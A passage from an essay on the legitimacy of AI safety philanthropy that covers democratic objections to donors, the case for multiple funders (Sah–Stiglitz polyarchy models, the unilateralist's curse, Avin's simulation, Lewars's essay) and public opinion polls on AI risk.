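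Boesch (2024), in *Private virtues, public vices*, another review of the book, doubts that such conditions are always insulting. A donor may sincerely think that students can't see the value of a liberal arts education, or even of a quiet dormitory, until they have experienced it. Saunders-Hastings asks only that donors minimise paternalism, which allows for cases like this. On her view, Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for new AI safety organisations, isn't paternalistic just because it lists the projects that Coefficient wants. It would be paternalistic if Coefficient kept overruling the founders about how to run their organisations because it trusted its judgment more than theirs.

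### Decisions that citizens must make together

The political philosopher Eric Beerbohm worries that a donor who supplies a public good leaves everyone else with nothing to contribute. Such a donor is a "free provider", as opposed to a free rider, who enjoys a public good without contributing. Suppose a town's richest resident pays for all its public defenders, the lawyers who represent people too poor to hire one. Defendants may get better lawyers than before, but the other residents no longer do anything to meet their own obligation to give those defendants a fair trial.

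In the 2016 collection *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies*, Bernholz, Cordelli and Reich summarise the conclusion of Beerbohm's chapter: some responsibilities can only be met publicly, and it is objectionable to leave them to philanthropists even if philanthropists would get better results. In Duvoux's account of the chapter, the reason is that justice requires both the right distribution of goods and that citizens act together as equals through shared institutions.

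Lechterman agrees that results aren't everything, but he thinks Beerbohm gives the wrong reason. In his lecture slides *Is the Private Provision of Public Goods Illegitimate?*, he imagines a country whose citizens have all paid their fair share of tax. The Treasury loads the year's revenue onto a plane, a storm tears the plane open, and all the money lands on Mark Zuckerberg's porch. An obscure clause in the constitution lets him keep it. Zuckerberg, who has just read Beerbohm's chapter and feels guilty about his earlier philanthropy, uses the money to achieve social justice, and does so extremely efficiently.

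In this story, everyone has contributed and the results are excellent. Lechterman argues that if it still seems objectionable, the reason must be that nobody elected Zuckerberg to do this. The citizens have lost collective self-determination, the ability to direct the basic terms of their life together through representatives. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who likens people without this control to hotel guests when they should be like homeowners.

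The porch example supports Lechterman's argument less clearly than he needs. Most people would think that Zuckerberg ought to return the money whatever the constitution allowed, so some of their unease may be about taking what belongs to others. And if Duvoux describes Beerbohm correctly, the example may not count against Beerbohm's view, because Zuckerberg acts alone even though the citizens pay together.

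In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), Lechterman calls the underlying ideal democratic sovereignty and limits it to essential public goods, meaning those that justice requires, including police, national defence and a decent social minimum. In his summary of the book for HistPhil (2022), he writes that inviting donors to pay for such goods hands control of citizens' vital interests to people whom citizens have not authorised and who don't answer to them.

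He thinks donors may supply other public goods and that the state should even subsidise this, partly because majorities overlook what minorities want and partly because public debate depends on organisations that need funding. He also does not claim that private provision of essential goods is always wrong overall. If the government will not feed people, a donor who feeds them may be acting rightly, though the citizens have still lost something.

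### Whether the money belongs to the donor

The objections so far grant that donors own what they give. Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, doubts this. In *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy* (2016), she starts from a principle few would dispute, that "debtors cannot be choosers." If the money in your pocket is mine, you may not choose between returning it and giving it to someone you like better.

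Cordelli then argues that many rich people are in this position. Under just institutions, people pay their fair share of tax and may do what they like with the rest. But suppose a government fails to provide decent schools and health care for everyone. The rich pay less tax than they should and buy these services for themselves, while poor people go without. The rich have then gained from an injustice and owe compensation. She thinks that even those who gained nothing may owe it, because citizens of a democracy can be liable for what their state does in their name, however they voted.

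Cordelli argues that donors are repaying a debt, so they shouldn't choose causes by how meaningful they find them. Recipients don't get to choose the form of repayment either. She would have donors help fellow citizens reach the minimum that justice guarantees, starting with urgent needs such as primary education and maternal care, and have governments tie tax deductions to such causes. In *The Duties of Private Donors*, she calls the duty transitional because public institutions should eventually take it over.

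If she is right, the main premise of Coyne's defence of the freedom to give, that the property is the donor's, is false. Effective altruists, who try to find the uses of money that do the most good, also assume that donors are entitled to choose among charities, and she rejects that assumption.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024), by Lechterman, Saunders-Hastings and Reich, Cordelli's argument covers everything that donors own beyond what they would have under just institutions. Nobody knows what that figure would be for Moskovitz. A strict egalitarian might say that he owes almost all of his fortune. On a more permissive view of justice, he could pay the whole debt and still have $160m for Resolution. Her argument is therefore strong against donors who assume that they may do as they like with all their money, but it can't rule out a particular grant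 without a theory of how rich anyone may justly become.

### When governments are not democratic enough either

All these critics compare donors with citizens who decide as equals, but no actual government works that way. Coyne's complaints about uninformed voters and unelected officials apply to real governments, and rich people also influence elections. Saunders-Hastings told Wisehart that it would be a mistake to write as though public institutions were perfectly democratic, and she doesn't want governments to take over everything that donors now do. She would prefer to give more control to the people a decision affects, which sometimes means keeping the donor involved on different terms.

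According to Boesch, her book goes further, holding that undemocratic influence by rich donors is often acceptable when it acts as a "countervailing force" against more powerful undemocratic influences. This could justify much of what AI safety donors do, since AI companies have far more money and a direct interest in the rules. But this only works if donors actually weaken the companies' influence. Two rich groups arguing over a law may leave ordinary citizens with no more say than when there was only one. Donors also need some independence from the AI industry, and Moskovitz's and Tallinn's independence is incomplete if Chen is right that their fortunes depend heavily on AI.

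Lechterman and Saunders-Hastings reviewed each other's books in *Perspectives on Politics* in 2023, and their exchange is mostly about whether an ideal of democracy can guide countries that fall well short of it. Saunders-Hastings, reviewing *The Tyranny of Generosity*, points out that Lechterman wants to subsidise giving partly to protect minorities from majority rule. But in many real democracies, powerful economic interests have captured the institutions, and majorities don't rule.

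She also acknowledges that bad government can strengthen the case for donors. If public institutions ignore people, keeping philanthropists out of essential services may preserve very little democratic control. People might have more say through a voluntary organisation than through a hostile state. She asks how just and democratic a government must be before it may claim a monopoly on providing essential goods.

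Lechterman answers that much depends on how long the defects last. A few years of judges misusing their powers would be a poor reason to abolish judicial review, and he thinks the same about subsidies for giving. Where donors act in place of a government, he thinks they can inherit some of its democratic duties. They should give the people affected a real chance to contribute to decisions and oversee them, and should treat the arrangement as temporary. He admits that he can't say in the abstract exactly when such exceptions apply.

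This seems the more useful answer for a donor who has to decide now. Under it, Coefficient may fund work that governments neglect, but should give outsiders some oversight and avoid making public funding harder to establish. His answer is less helpful about who those outsiders should be. An AI disaster could harm people everywhere, and more than 95% of them live outside the United States. Those people would have had no more say if Congress had voted on the Resolution grant than they had in Coefficient's decision.

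In some cases donors take away little democratic control because there was little to begin with. That reduces the harm they do, but it doesn't give them any legitimacy of their own. Unlike a foundation, a legislature that listens too much to the rich still has to face poor voters.

### A research grant and a policy grant

The objections apply very differently to different grants, such as the real grant to Resolution and an imaginary one in which a foundation pays $3m for twenty AI specialists to work for a year in the offices of members of Congress.

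Cordelli's objection applies equally to both grants. If the donor owes the money to people without decent schools or health care, neither grant repays them. Safety research might help protect them from an AI disaster, but that wouldn't restore what an unjust system has already taken from them. Cordelli does think that rich people should support political reform, and she might make an exception for policy staff who worked on fairer public services, though specialists in AI risk would not qualify.

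Reich's complaint about accountability also applies to both, since the public can't remove either donor. The subsidy is harder to defend for the policy grant, because some taxpayers who share the cost of the congressional staff are paying to move their own representatives towards laws they oppose. Taxpayers who share the cost of Resolution's work get research that may benefit them.

For Saunders-Hastings, the research grant raises a limited concern, because a government that prefers another approach can fund it. The concern is still real, because if AI companies adopt Resolution's methods, one donor's choice will have shaped everyone's safety. Bernholz and colleagues quote a policy analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science who made the general point that rich individuals' preferences increasingly shape science, while national priorities and peer review shape it less.

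Her objection to the policy grant is stronger. Members of Congress would be free to refuse the specialists, just as state officials were free to refuse the Gates Foundation's money, but she doesn't think an official's consent settles the matter. A donor who pays for the person drafting an AI bill has more influence over it than a constituent who writes a letter. Much would depend on who picks the specialists. If the foundation selects only people who share its view of AI risk, members who lack the time or knowledge to notice may mistake that view for neutral advice.

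Lechterman's theory applies least clearly to Resolution. Protection from an AI catastrophe looks like national defence, which he counts as an essential good that the state must provide. Alignment research contributes to that protection only indirectly, like university research that an army later uses, and a donor can pay for it without taking the state's place. The objection would be much stronger if donors or companies also decided how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept, because that choice affects citizens' most basic rights and better research can't settle it.

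The policy grant is harder to justify under Lechterman's theory, because lawmaking is clearly something citizens must control together. Beerbohm's argument applies here too. Congress can hire its own AI experts, but the longer a foundation supplies them free, the less reason Congress has to pay for them. It might then become unable to regulate AI without the foundation's help. In alignment research, free provision by donors has not stopped every government from contributing, as Britain's Alignment Project shows.

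Donors who pay for policy staff also have a stronger case that they counterbalance AI companies. If those companies send lobbyists to every office, legislators may need someone who can tell them when a company is wrong. By Saunders-Hastings's standards, this could justify the grant for a time, although publicly paid specialists would do the same job with less harm to democracy.

Suppose the foundation paid the same twenty people to work at a think tank that published its reports under its own name. They would influence Congress less directly, and everyone would know that they represented one side of an argument. Lechterman thinks a democracy needs such organisations. He would still object that rich people can pay for many more of them than poor people can, so he would have donors fund them with vouchers instead of cash.

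## The argument that several flawed funders are safer than one

A critic can deny that any donor has the standing to set priorities for AI safety and still prefer ten donors to one. Pluralism is the claim that many separate deciders are better than one, and people defend it in two ways. According to the value form, people disagree about what is worth paying for, and with more deciders, more people's aims get some money. According to the robustness form, every decider makes mistakes, but several are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. If everyone agreed on what to aim for, the value form would no longer apply, but depending on one funder would still be risky.

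### More than one idea of the public good

Reich's pluralism argument is about values. A democratic government decides what counts as a public good and how much of each to supply. Without foundations, it would have a near monopoly on those decisions. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* quotes his claim that foundations can weaken government orthodoxy by "decentralizing the definition and distribution of public goods".

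In Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin adds that American elections are winner-take-all, so a large minority can end up with no policy it wanted. A foundation lets some minorities put their ideas into practice when they could otherwise only voice them. Shiffrin concedes that these are mostly minorities that rich people belong to.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), made a broader case for independent wealth in his chapter on employment and independence. Most people are employees, and few have the money or freedom to back an unpopular cause for long. A person of independent means can pay for art, research or a new moral idea years before a majority sees any point in it. Hayek's examples include prison reform and the abolition of slavery, which for a long time only a few idealists supported.

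This argument works best for donors who add to what the public already has. Aaron Horvath, who co-wrote a chapter in the collection by Bernholz and colleagues, calls this contributory philanthropy and contrasts it with giving that tries to disrupt public provision. A donor who replaces a public service with a private one may leave people with no more choice than before.

The value form also needs donors who disagree with one another and with the government. Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits*, a reply to Reich, objects that the people who create and run foundations are often political campaign donors or close to them. If so, their foundations would add little variety to what politicians already offer. Reich calls himself "ambivalent" about this defence in Boston Review, because ordinary citizens' gifts might serve just as well. A million small donors probably have more ideas of what is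 good than a dozen billionaires.

### What the robustness form assumes

Shiffrin also gives a reason for having several funders that doesn't depend on differing values. If an independent body such as the Gates Foundation tries an alternative to the government's policy on teacher testing, and the government turns out to be right, people can be more confident in the policy. She thinks foundations can check one another in the same way.

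In full, the robustness argument has four premises:

1. Every funder will sometimes reject good projects and back bad ones, and nobody can tell beforehand which funder will be wrong about what.
2. People whom one funder turns down can get enough money from another.
3. The funders' failures are largely independent, so when one goes wrong, the others usually don't go wrong in the same way.
4. The good done by projects that a single funder would have missed outweighs the harm done by additional bad projects and the cost of running several organisations.

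If all four hold, several flawed funders are safer than one.

Few people would dispute that funders make mistakes, but the premise about second chances is doubtful for very large grants. By Manifund's figures, apart from Coefficient, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give away more than $160m in all of 2026, so Resolution had almost no other funders to ask for a grant of that size.

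The argument depends mostly on the funders being independent of one another. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education, complained in the same forum that several large foundations were pushing one coordinated programme on American schools. Reich wondered whether she would be celebrating the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations if they had promoted reforms she liked. He may be right about her motives, but the coordination matters whoever is right about schools. When three foundations back the same programme, a reformer with a different idea who is rejected by one has no better chance with the others, and all three will make the same mistake if the programme is wrong.

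Funders that are separate organizations aren't necessarily independent, since they may still hire from the same circle, trust the same forecasts or hold shares in the same company. Determining whether AI safety's funders differ enough requires evidence about those funders, which a general model can't provide.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how the arrangement of fallible decision-makers affects the errors that an organisation or economy makes. The decision-makers all want the same thing, so the paper bears only on the robustness form of the argument. Projects are either good or bad. Each decision-maker is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one, but sometimes rejects good projects and approves bad ones.

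In a hierarchy, a project goes first to a lower manager and then, if that manager approves, to a higher one. It proceeds only if both approve. In a polyarchy, either manager can launch the project alone, without knowing whether the other has already turned it down.

If each manager approves a given project with probability *p*, and they judge independently, a hierarchy of two approves it with probability *p*². A polyarchy of two approves it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is higher unless *p* is 0 or 1. If each manager approves 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, the hierarchy approves 36% of the good and 1% of the bad, while the polyarchy approves 84% of the good and 19% of the bad. A polyarchy therefore works better when deciders mostly err by rejecting good projects, and a hierarchy works better when approving a bad one is the greater danger.

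Real funding combines hierarchy and polyarchy. A typical grant at Coefficient needs approval from its main investigator and one other person, which makes a small hierarchy, though the two people can talk to each other. Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together form a polyarchy, because each can fund a project that the others have refused.

Deciders can also change their standards to suit the arrangement. In a polyarchy, a sensible funder sets a higher bar, both because nobody will check its decision and because other funders have already rejected some of the applicants. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, reports that in the cases he and Stiglitz analysed, polyarchies still did better when the deciders' information was very poor.

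He suggests that this matters most for unfamiliar ideas. Almost every large office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for photocopying. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, though one of them later accepted it. If there had been only one equipment company or one journal, either idea might have been lost. However, these examples were chosen because the ideas succeeded, and there is no comparable list of worthless inventions that also found one company willing to pay for them.

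Sah adds that a system of approval affects what people propose. If inventors know that unfamiliar projects will almost certainly fail to get money, they stop inventing them. A funder may then look at its applications and conclude, wrongly, that it isn't missing anything.

### Three funders and two hundred projects

Suppose 100 good projects and 100 bad ones need money. Three funders assess every project independently, and each funder would back 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. On average, their decisions would divide the projects as follows.

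| Funders who say yes | Good projects | Bad projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 72.9 |
| Exactly one | 28.8 | 24.3 |
| Exactly two | 43.2 | 2.7 |
| All three | 21.6 | 0.1 |

If any one of them can fund a project, everything below the top row goes ahead, which is 93.6% of the good projects and 27.1% of the bad. A single funder would have backed 60% and 10%. The two additional funders bring 33.6 more good projects and 17.1 more bad ones. This is an improvement only if the harm from a bad project is less than about twice the benefit from a good one. A grant that only wastes its money will usually meet that condition.

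Each new funder adds fewer good projects than the one before, but nearly as many bad ones. After the first funder has made its choices, 40 good and 90 bad projects remain. The second funds 24 of the good and 9 of the bad, leaving 16 good and 81 bad. The third funds 9.6 of the remaining good projects and 8.1 of the bad.

These funders could also vote on each project. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extend their model to committees of any size that require a minimum number of approvals. If two of the three funders must agree, they back 64.8% of the good projects and 2.8% of the bad, which is better than a single funder on both counts. This is also better than letting any one of them fund a project alone if a bad project does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a good one does good. Above 16 times, requiring all three to agree is best. The general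 rule is to fund a project if projects with the same number of approvals do more good than harm on average.

If the three funders share one judgement half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same adviser, they back 76.8% of the good projects and 18.6% of the bad. The gain over a single funder halves, from 33.6 good projects to 16.8, and the added harm also halves, so the break-even point stays at about two. If they always shared one judgement, they would back the same projects as a single funder but have the added cost of running two more offices.

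The example also assumes there is enough money to fund every project that any funder approves. A single funder backs 70 projects, while three who can act alone back about 121. If the three had only enough money for 70 and chose at random among those they approved, they would fund about 54 good projects and 16 bad ones, which is worse than the single funder's 60 good and 10 bad. So the case for letting many funders act alone is stronger when money is plentiful and good projects are hard to recognise. AI safety may soon be in that position if much of the new AI wealth reaches it.

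Dividing a fixed sum of money has a different advantage, which Sah explains using the example of investment managers. If several equally able managers each invest part of a fortune independently, the average return is the same as with one manager, but the results vary less. With three managers, the typical deviation from the average falls by about 42%. This matters when one very bad outcome does lasting damage. For example, a research group that closes for lack of money doesn't re-form when funding recovers two years later, because its staff have found other jobs.

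Sah also considers two possible advantages of centralisation: one large organisation can coordinate its work and spread its costs, and people will take more trouble to choose good leaders because so much depends on them. He replies that coordination causes delays and spreads errors. Careful selection of leaders also works less well than hoped, because ambitious candidates learn to satisfy the test and nobody can foresee which abilities a changing world will need. These replies matter a good deal in a field as new as alignment, where experts disagree about what good work looks like.

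### When one yes is enough to do harm

The same arithmetic is dangerous when a project can hurt people who had no say in it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want to do good and can each launch a project alone. A harmful project will go ahead if even one member overestimates its value, which becomes more likely as the group grows. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

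In their model, a project has a true value *V*, and each person estimates it with a random error that is zero on average. Suppose *V* is −1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a beneficial one. If *N* people judge independently and any one of them can act alone, the chance that the project goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*. The table gives the results for different groups.

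| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One funder | 16% |
| Five funders, any of whom can act | 58% |
| Fourteen funders, any of whom can act | 91% |
| Five funders who take a majority vote | 3% |
| Five funders who average their estimates | 1% |

Nobody in this model is selfish, reckless or biased. As the group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further above it. The most optimistic person is the one who acts. In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin decided that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

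Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for the group to share its information and reasons before anyone acts, though this takes time and may not end the disagreement, and some information is dangerous to share.

Funders who cannot consult each other can still allow for being one of several who could act. Experienced bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a funder can ask whether a project would still look good if every other possible funder had refused it. Under one set of assumptions, a sole decision-maker should proceed whenever the estimated value is above zero, while each member of a group of four should proceed only if it is above 1.

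Finally, the members can keep their opinions but leave the decision to a shared rule or a group. They might follow existing law, hold a vote or, if they can't hold one, act on the result they would expect. A rule that only the tallest member may decide would also remove the curse, but nobody would accept it. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

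Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means will lean towards going ahead. Morally, the vote might have to include everyone the project would affect. This brings back the complaint that people outside the circle of AI safety donors have no say.

The curse is a minor problem for most research grants. If one funder in five pays for a useless study of how neural networks work, the others can ignore it. But suppose a proposal would publish a method for removing the safeguards from AI models, in the hope that companies will build better ones. Nobody can withdraw the method once it is out, and the harm might be 50 times the good a successful project does. In the example with three funders, letting any of them act alone would be disastrous. Having only one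 funder would do less damage, and requiring a majority vote would do less still. Only requiring all three to agree would do more good than harm.

So the right number of approvals depends on the project. It seems reasonable to let any funder back ordinary research alone, and to require wide agreement for anything hard to reverse. But an optimistic funder may not realize that a project is hazardous, and so may see no reason to consult anyone.

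If funders must all agree, one timid funder can block a project that everyone else rightly supports. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and their examples include vetoes at the United Nations Security Council. They also acknowledge that history may seem to favour people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, cites this acknowledgement as evidence that independent action is usually beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better. They add that the pressure to conform used to be so strong that some excess independence did good, and that this pressure may be weaker in science today.

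### Looking where nobody has looked

The curse concerns projects that funders should have refused, but a funder can also fail by repeatedly paying for work close to what it already knows. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin simulated this problem with a map on which each point is a possible research project, neighbouring points are similar projects, and height represents how valuable the results would be. Scientists start in random places, complete a grant lasting two to seven years and then try to move to the highest neighbouring point.

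When their grants end, they compete with newcomers for money from one central funder. Avin compared several ways of choosing:

- The funder picks the most valuable projects among those that resemble past work, which stands for review by fellow scientists.
- The funder draws lots among all applicants.
- The funder keeps paying the people it already supports.
- The funder splits its money between the best familiar projects and a lottery among unfamiliar ones.
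- An all-knowing funder picks the most valuable projects anywhere. No real funder could do this, so it serves only as a benchmark.

The value of research projects changes as people work. Once a project is finished, repeating it has no value. A major discovery makes similar projects less valuable, but it also creates valuable new projects in a different area.

On large maps, with 10,000 or more possible projects, the lottery produced much more valuable knowledge over 50 simulated years than peer review. Splitting the money also beat peer review. When all three kinds of change were at work, the lottery and splitting the money both did about as well as the all-knowing funder. Reviewers could judge only projects within two steps of earlier ones, so they kept funding areas that scientists had already explored. Their disadvantage shrank when they could judge more distant projects.

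The argument depends on how well reviewers judge novel work, and Avin has some evidence that they judge it badly. A study by Boudreau and colleagues found that proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and that scores fell steeply when more than 70% were. But the model leaves out much that would favour reviewers. In it, all scientists are equally able, experience doesn't improve their work, and they share nothing until a grant ends. Even the worst project does no harm, so the curse cannot arise.

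Avin's model is only indirectly relevant to pluralism. Every simulation has a single funder, so the results compare methods of selection and don't directly test whether several funders are better than one. Coefficient could get some of the benefit of exploration by itself if it allocated part of its budget by lottery. Additional funders help with exploration only if they are willing to look in different places. Five funders whose reviewers all distrust unfamiliar work would leave the same areas unexplored.

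### Two Coefficient Givings

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, applied the robustness argument to AI wealth in a July 2026 essay, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*. He would prefer that 2027 had two organisations of Coefficient's current size rather than a single Coefficient that had doubled, though the total money would be the same.

His test for excessive concentration is whether another funder could take over as a group's main supporter if the present one left. He thinks many of Coefficient's grantees would fail it, and also many of those supported by GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. He has five complaints about this:

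- A group's survival can depend on one programme officer's uncertain judgement. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea.
- The funder's blind spots become the whole field's blind spots. He thinks clever people in separate organisations correct each other better than the same people in one office.
- A scandal or a loss of assets at one organisation can damage everything it supports. The FTX Foundation, funded by a cryptocurrency fortune, did great damage when it collapsed, although it supplied a fairly small share of the money in effective altruism.
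- No funder suits every kind of grant. Assessing a $100m proposal takes different methods, and a different appetite for risk, from assessing a new group that needs $100,000 before its savings run out.
- A dominant funder influences which causes and organisations anyone evaluates at all, because smaller funders tend to follow its assessments.

The complaint about strategy meetings is the most telling because it describes a harm that no list of grants would reveal. As in Sah's point about inventors, people drop an idea before the funder can reject it. Shiffrin similarly worried that universities might start making academic decisions to please a foundation.

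Lewars overstates the imbalance in AI safety when he writes that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder. Manifund estimates that in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation will give a quarter as much as Coefficient, and Longview a fifth. Lewars also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, which would delay the granting of new money. Coefficient's AI safety commitments have more than doubled in each of the past two years, but he was writing about its giving across all causes, which may be harder to increase that quickly.

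He raises several objections to his own proposal. New organisations might poach the few experienced grantmakers, or hire people with the same views as those already in the field. They would probably make worse grants at first. Two funders also cost more to run than one, and may accidentally pay for the same work. On staff, he answers that talent exists outside effective altruism, and points to about 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Those workers are more obviously useful for global health than for judging alignment research. On quality, he accepts a short-term loss for a later gain, which is harder to accept for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years.

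Lewars takes the unilateralist's curse most seriously. He replies that there is only enough money for perhaps fifteen large funders, not hundreds, and that a few professional organisations can compare notes, whereas a lone funder has no peer to dissuade it. But even fifteen funders are enough to make the curse a serious problem if they act alone. In the model above, at least one of fourteen such funders approves the harmful project 91% of the time, and with five it still happens more than half the time. His point about comparing notes is much stronger, because five funders who vote or pool their estimates make far fewer such mistakes than one does, provided they actually consult each other and sometimes give way.

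He also claims, not quite correctly, that none of the remedies in the original paper gives the decision to one person. The rule about the tallest member does, though Bostrom and colleagues mention it mainly to show that better rules exist.

Lewars cites Warren Buffett as a warning. In 2006, Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation when he could have set up his own. Many people admired him for avoiding duplication, but Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have made global health less dependent on one institution's judgement and reputation. Buffett has since left the foundation out of his estate plans and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts, though Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentration were the main reason.

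He wants Coefficient to stay as large as it is. He advises newly rich donors to divide their money between established grantmakers and smaller ones that could grow, and he thinks anyone planning to give more than $100m should consider helping to build a new one. He acknowledges that he has an interest in this advice. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises donors on such decisions, and he manages a global health fund that gives about $3m a year and would like to give much more. This is a reason to check his figures, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of independent error.

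### Whose money it has to be

That arithmetic applies to public funders as well as rich donors. Three public agencies with separate budgets and staff would do as well as three foundations if their judgements were as good and as independent. The American government could, for instance, have DARPA and the National Science Foundation run competing alignment programmes instead of sharing one.

Even Hayek's case for independent wealth doesn't favour the people who happen to have it. He thought it might be worth giving a fortune to one person in every hundred or thousand, chosen at random, to use as they liked, provided that the group represented most tastes and opinions. He defended inheritance partly because it already gives some people this freedom, and they usually grow up prepared for it.

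The argument for having several funders justifies relying on these donors only if we also assume that people with large fortunes are especially good at spending them for others. In Boston Review, Saunders-Hastings argues that this hidden assumption is the most troubling thing about foundations' influence, and that the public should treat it with "the deepest suspicion". Her grant juries or Lechterman's vouchers could also spread decisions among many people.

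Donors can reasonably reply that a legislature can cut all its agencies' budgets at once, a risk that a private endowment doesn't share. While governments fund so little alignment research, private funders may also be the only source of a second opinion. This is a practical reason to keep private money in the field, but it doesn't give any donor the standing to decide for everyone else. It is also strongest for small donors who differ from the rest. As Coefficient's share of the money grows, the field depends more on a single funder's judgement.

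## Whose priorities AI safety donors advance

If the field depends this much on one funder's judgement, it matters whose judgement it is. Critics of philanthropy often complain that it entrenches the views of the wealthy. They could mean that donors hold opinions that are common among rich people but rare among everyone else, or that a few donors have the money to act on opinions that hardly anyone shares, rich or poor. A survey of rich people can test only the first claim.

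### What rich Americans want

The best-known evidence that rich people want different things from government comes from interviews held in Chicago in 2011. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) reports the answers of 83 people from roughly the richest 1% of American households. Half of them had at least $7.5m. The table compares some of their answers with the general public's answers in other surveys.

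| The government should... | Wealthy | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools | 35% | 87% |
| See to it that everyone who wants to work can find a job | 19% | 68% |
| Set a minimum wage that keeps any family with a full-time worker out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| Provide national health insurance paid for by taxes | 32% | 61% |
| Redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich | 17% | 52% |

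In a sample of 83, chance can move a percentage by about 11 points in either direction, so chance doesn't explain gaps of 29 points or more. But all of them lived in or around one city, and only about 37% of the people approached agreed to take part. The public's answers also came from different surveys at different times.

The questions in the table are about jobs, taxes and public services, so the answers are weak evidence about AI safety. The wealthy respondents tended to favour cutting many federal programmes, but scientific research was one of the few they preferred to expand.

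*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) studied people more like AI safety's donors. It surveyed more than 600 founders and executives of technology companies and compared them with ordinary Americans and campaign donors. The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, liberal social policies and free trade but disliked regulation of business, a combination few other rich people shared. A comparison of computer science and biology students at Stanford found signs of the same pattern in people who had not yet made any money. The survey of entrepreneurs dates from 2017, however, before the AI boom and before several prominent technology investors moved to the right.

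By this standard, Jaan Tallinn is an unusual technology entrepreneur. According to Manifund, his funding priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, certification of data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Most people with money in AI would expect to lose from such rules. Tallinn might lose too, if Chen is right about how much of Tallinn's fortune depends on the industry.

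So AI safety donors are a poor example of rich people promoting the interests of their class. They look more typical if we consider what else the money could have bought. The widest gap in the Chicago study was over public schools, which are among the things Cordelli thinks donors owe their fellow citizens. And anyone who objects to plutocracy in principle can still object to billionaires with unusual priorities, because voters can't remove them either.

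### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to share the donors' worry about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Question wording can skew a single poll, but Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

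These results fit poorly with Weisbrod's theory, in which the government buys what the median voter wants and donors pay for what a minority wants. If the median voter fears AI, the government should already be buying a lot of protection. Perhaps the worry is too shallow to change many votes, the government is slow to respond, or voters want something other than research spending.

A nurse who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast might want a law to slow it down, research to make it safer, help for people who lose their jobs, or a ban on chatbots for children. Tallinn's speed limits are close to what she said, but she might dislike Resolution's plan, which depends on AI systems becoming good enough to do alignment research. Pollsters who ask only about worry or pace would count her as a supporter of both the limits and the plan.

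Questions about policy come a little closer to making people choose. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. This suggests that many people want rules at least as much as research. If so, donors who follow public opinion should fund more policy work, the kind of giving that Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman find hardest to justify. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief whose Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety research, founded the think tank that worked on the survey with Gallup.

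People also worry more about harms that are already happening than about catastrophe, according to three online experiments with 10,800 participants reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). So the public might want problems such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs to get more money than Coefficient's AI programme gives them. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme on AI's effects on young people, and Anthropic has committed $200m to studying and addressing AI's effects on work. The organisations with the greatest financial interest in AI may therefore fund work that matches the public's worries more closely than the independent donors do.

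To learn whether the public shares the donors' choices, a pollster would have to give people a fixed budget and describe real projects, including what funding each one would leave unfunded. Even then, an American sample would not represent the people in other countries whom an AI disaster would affect.

### Whether donors helped to create the worry

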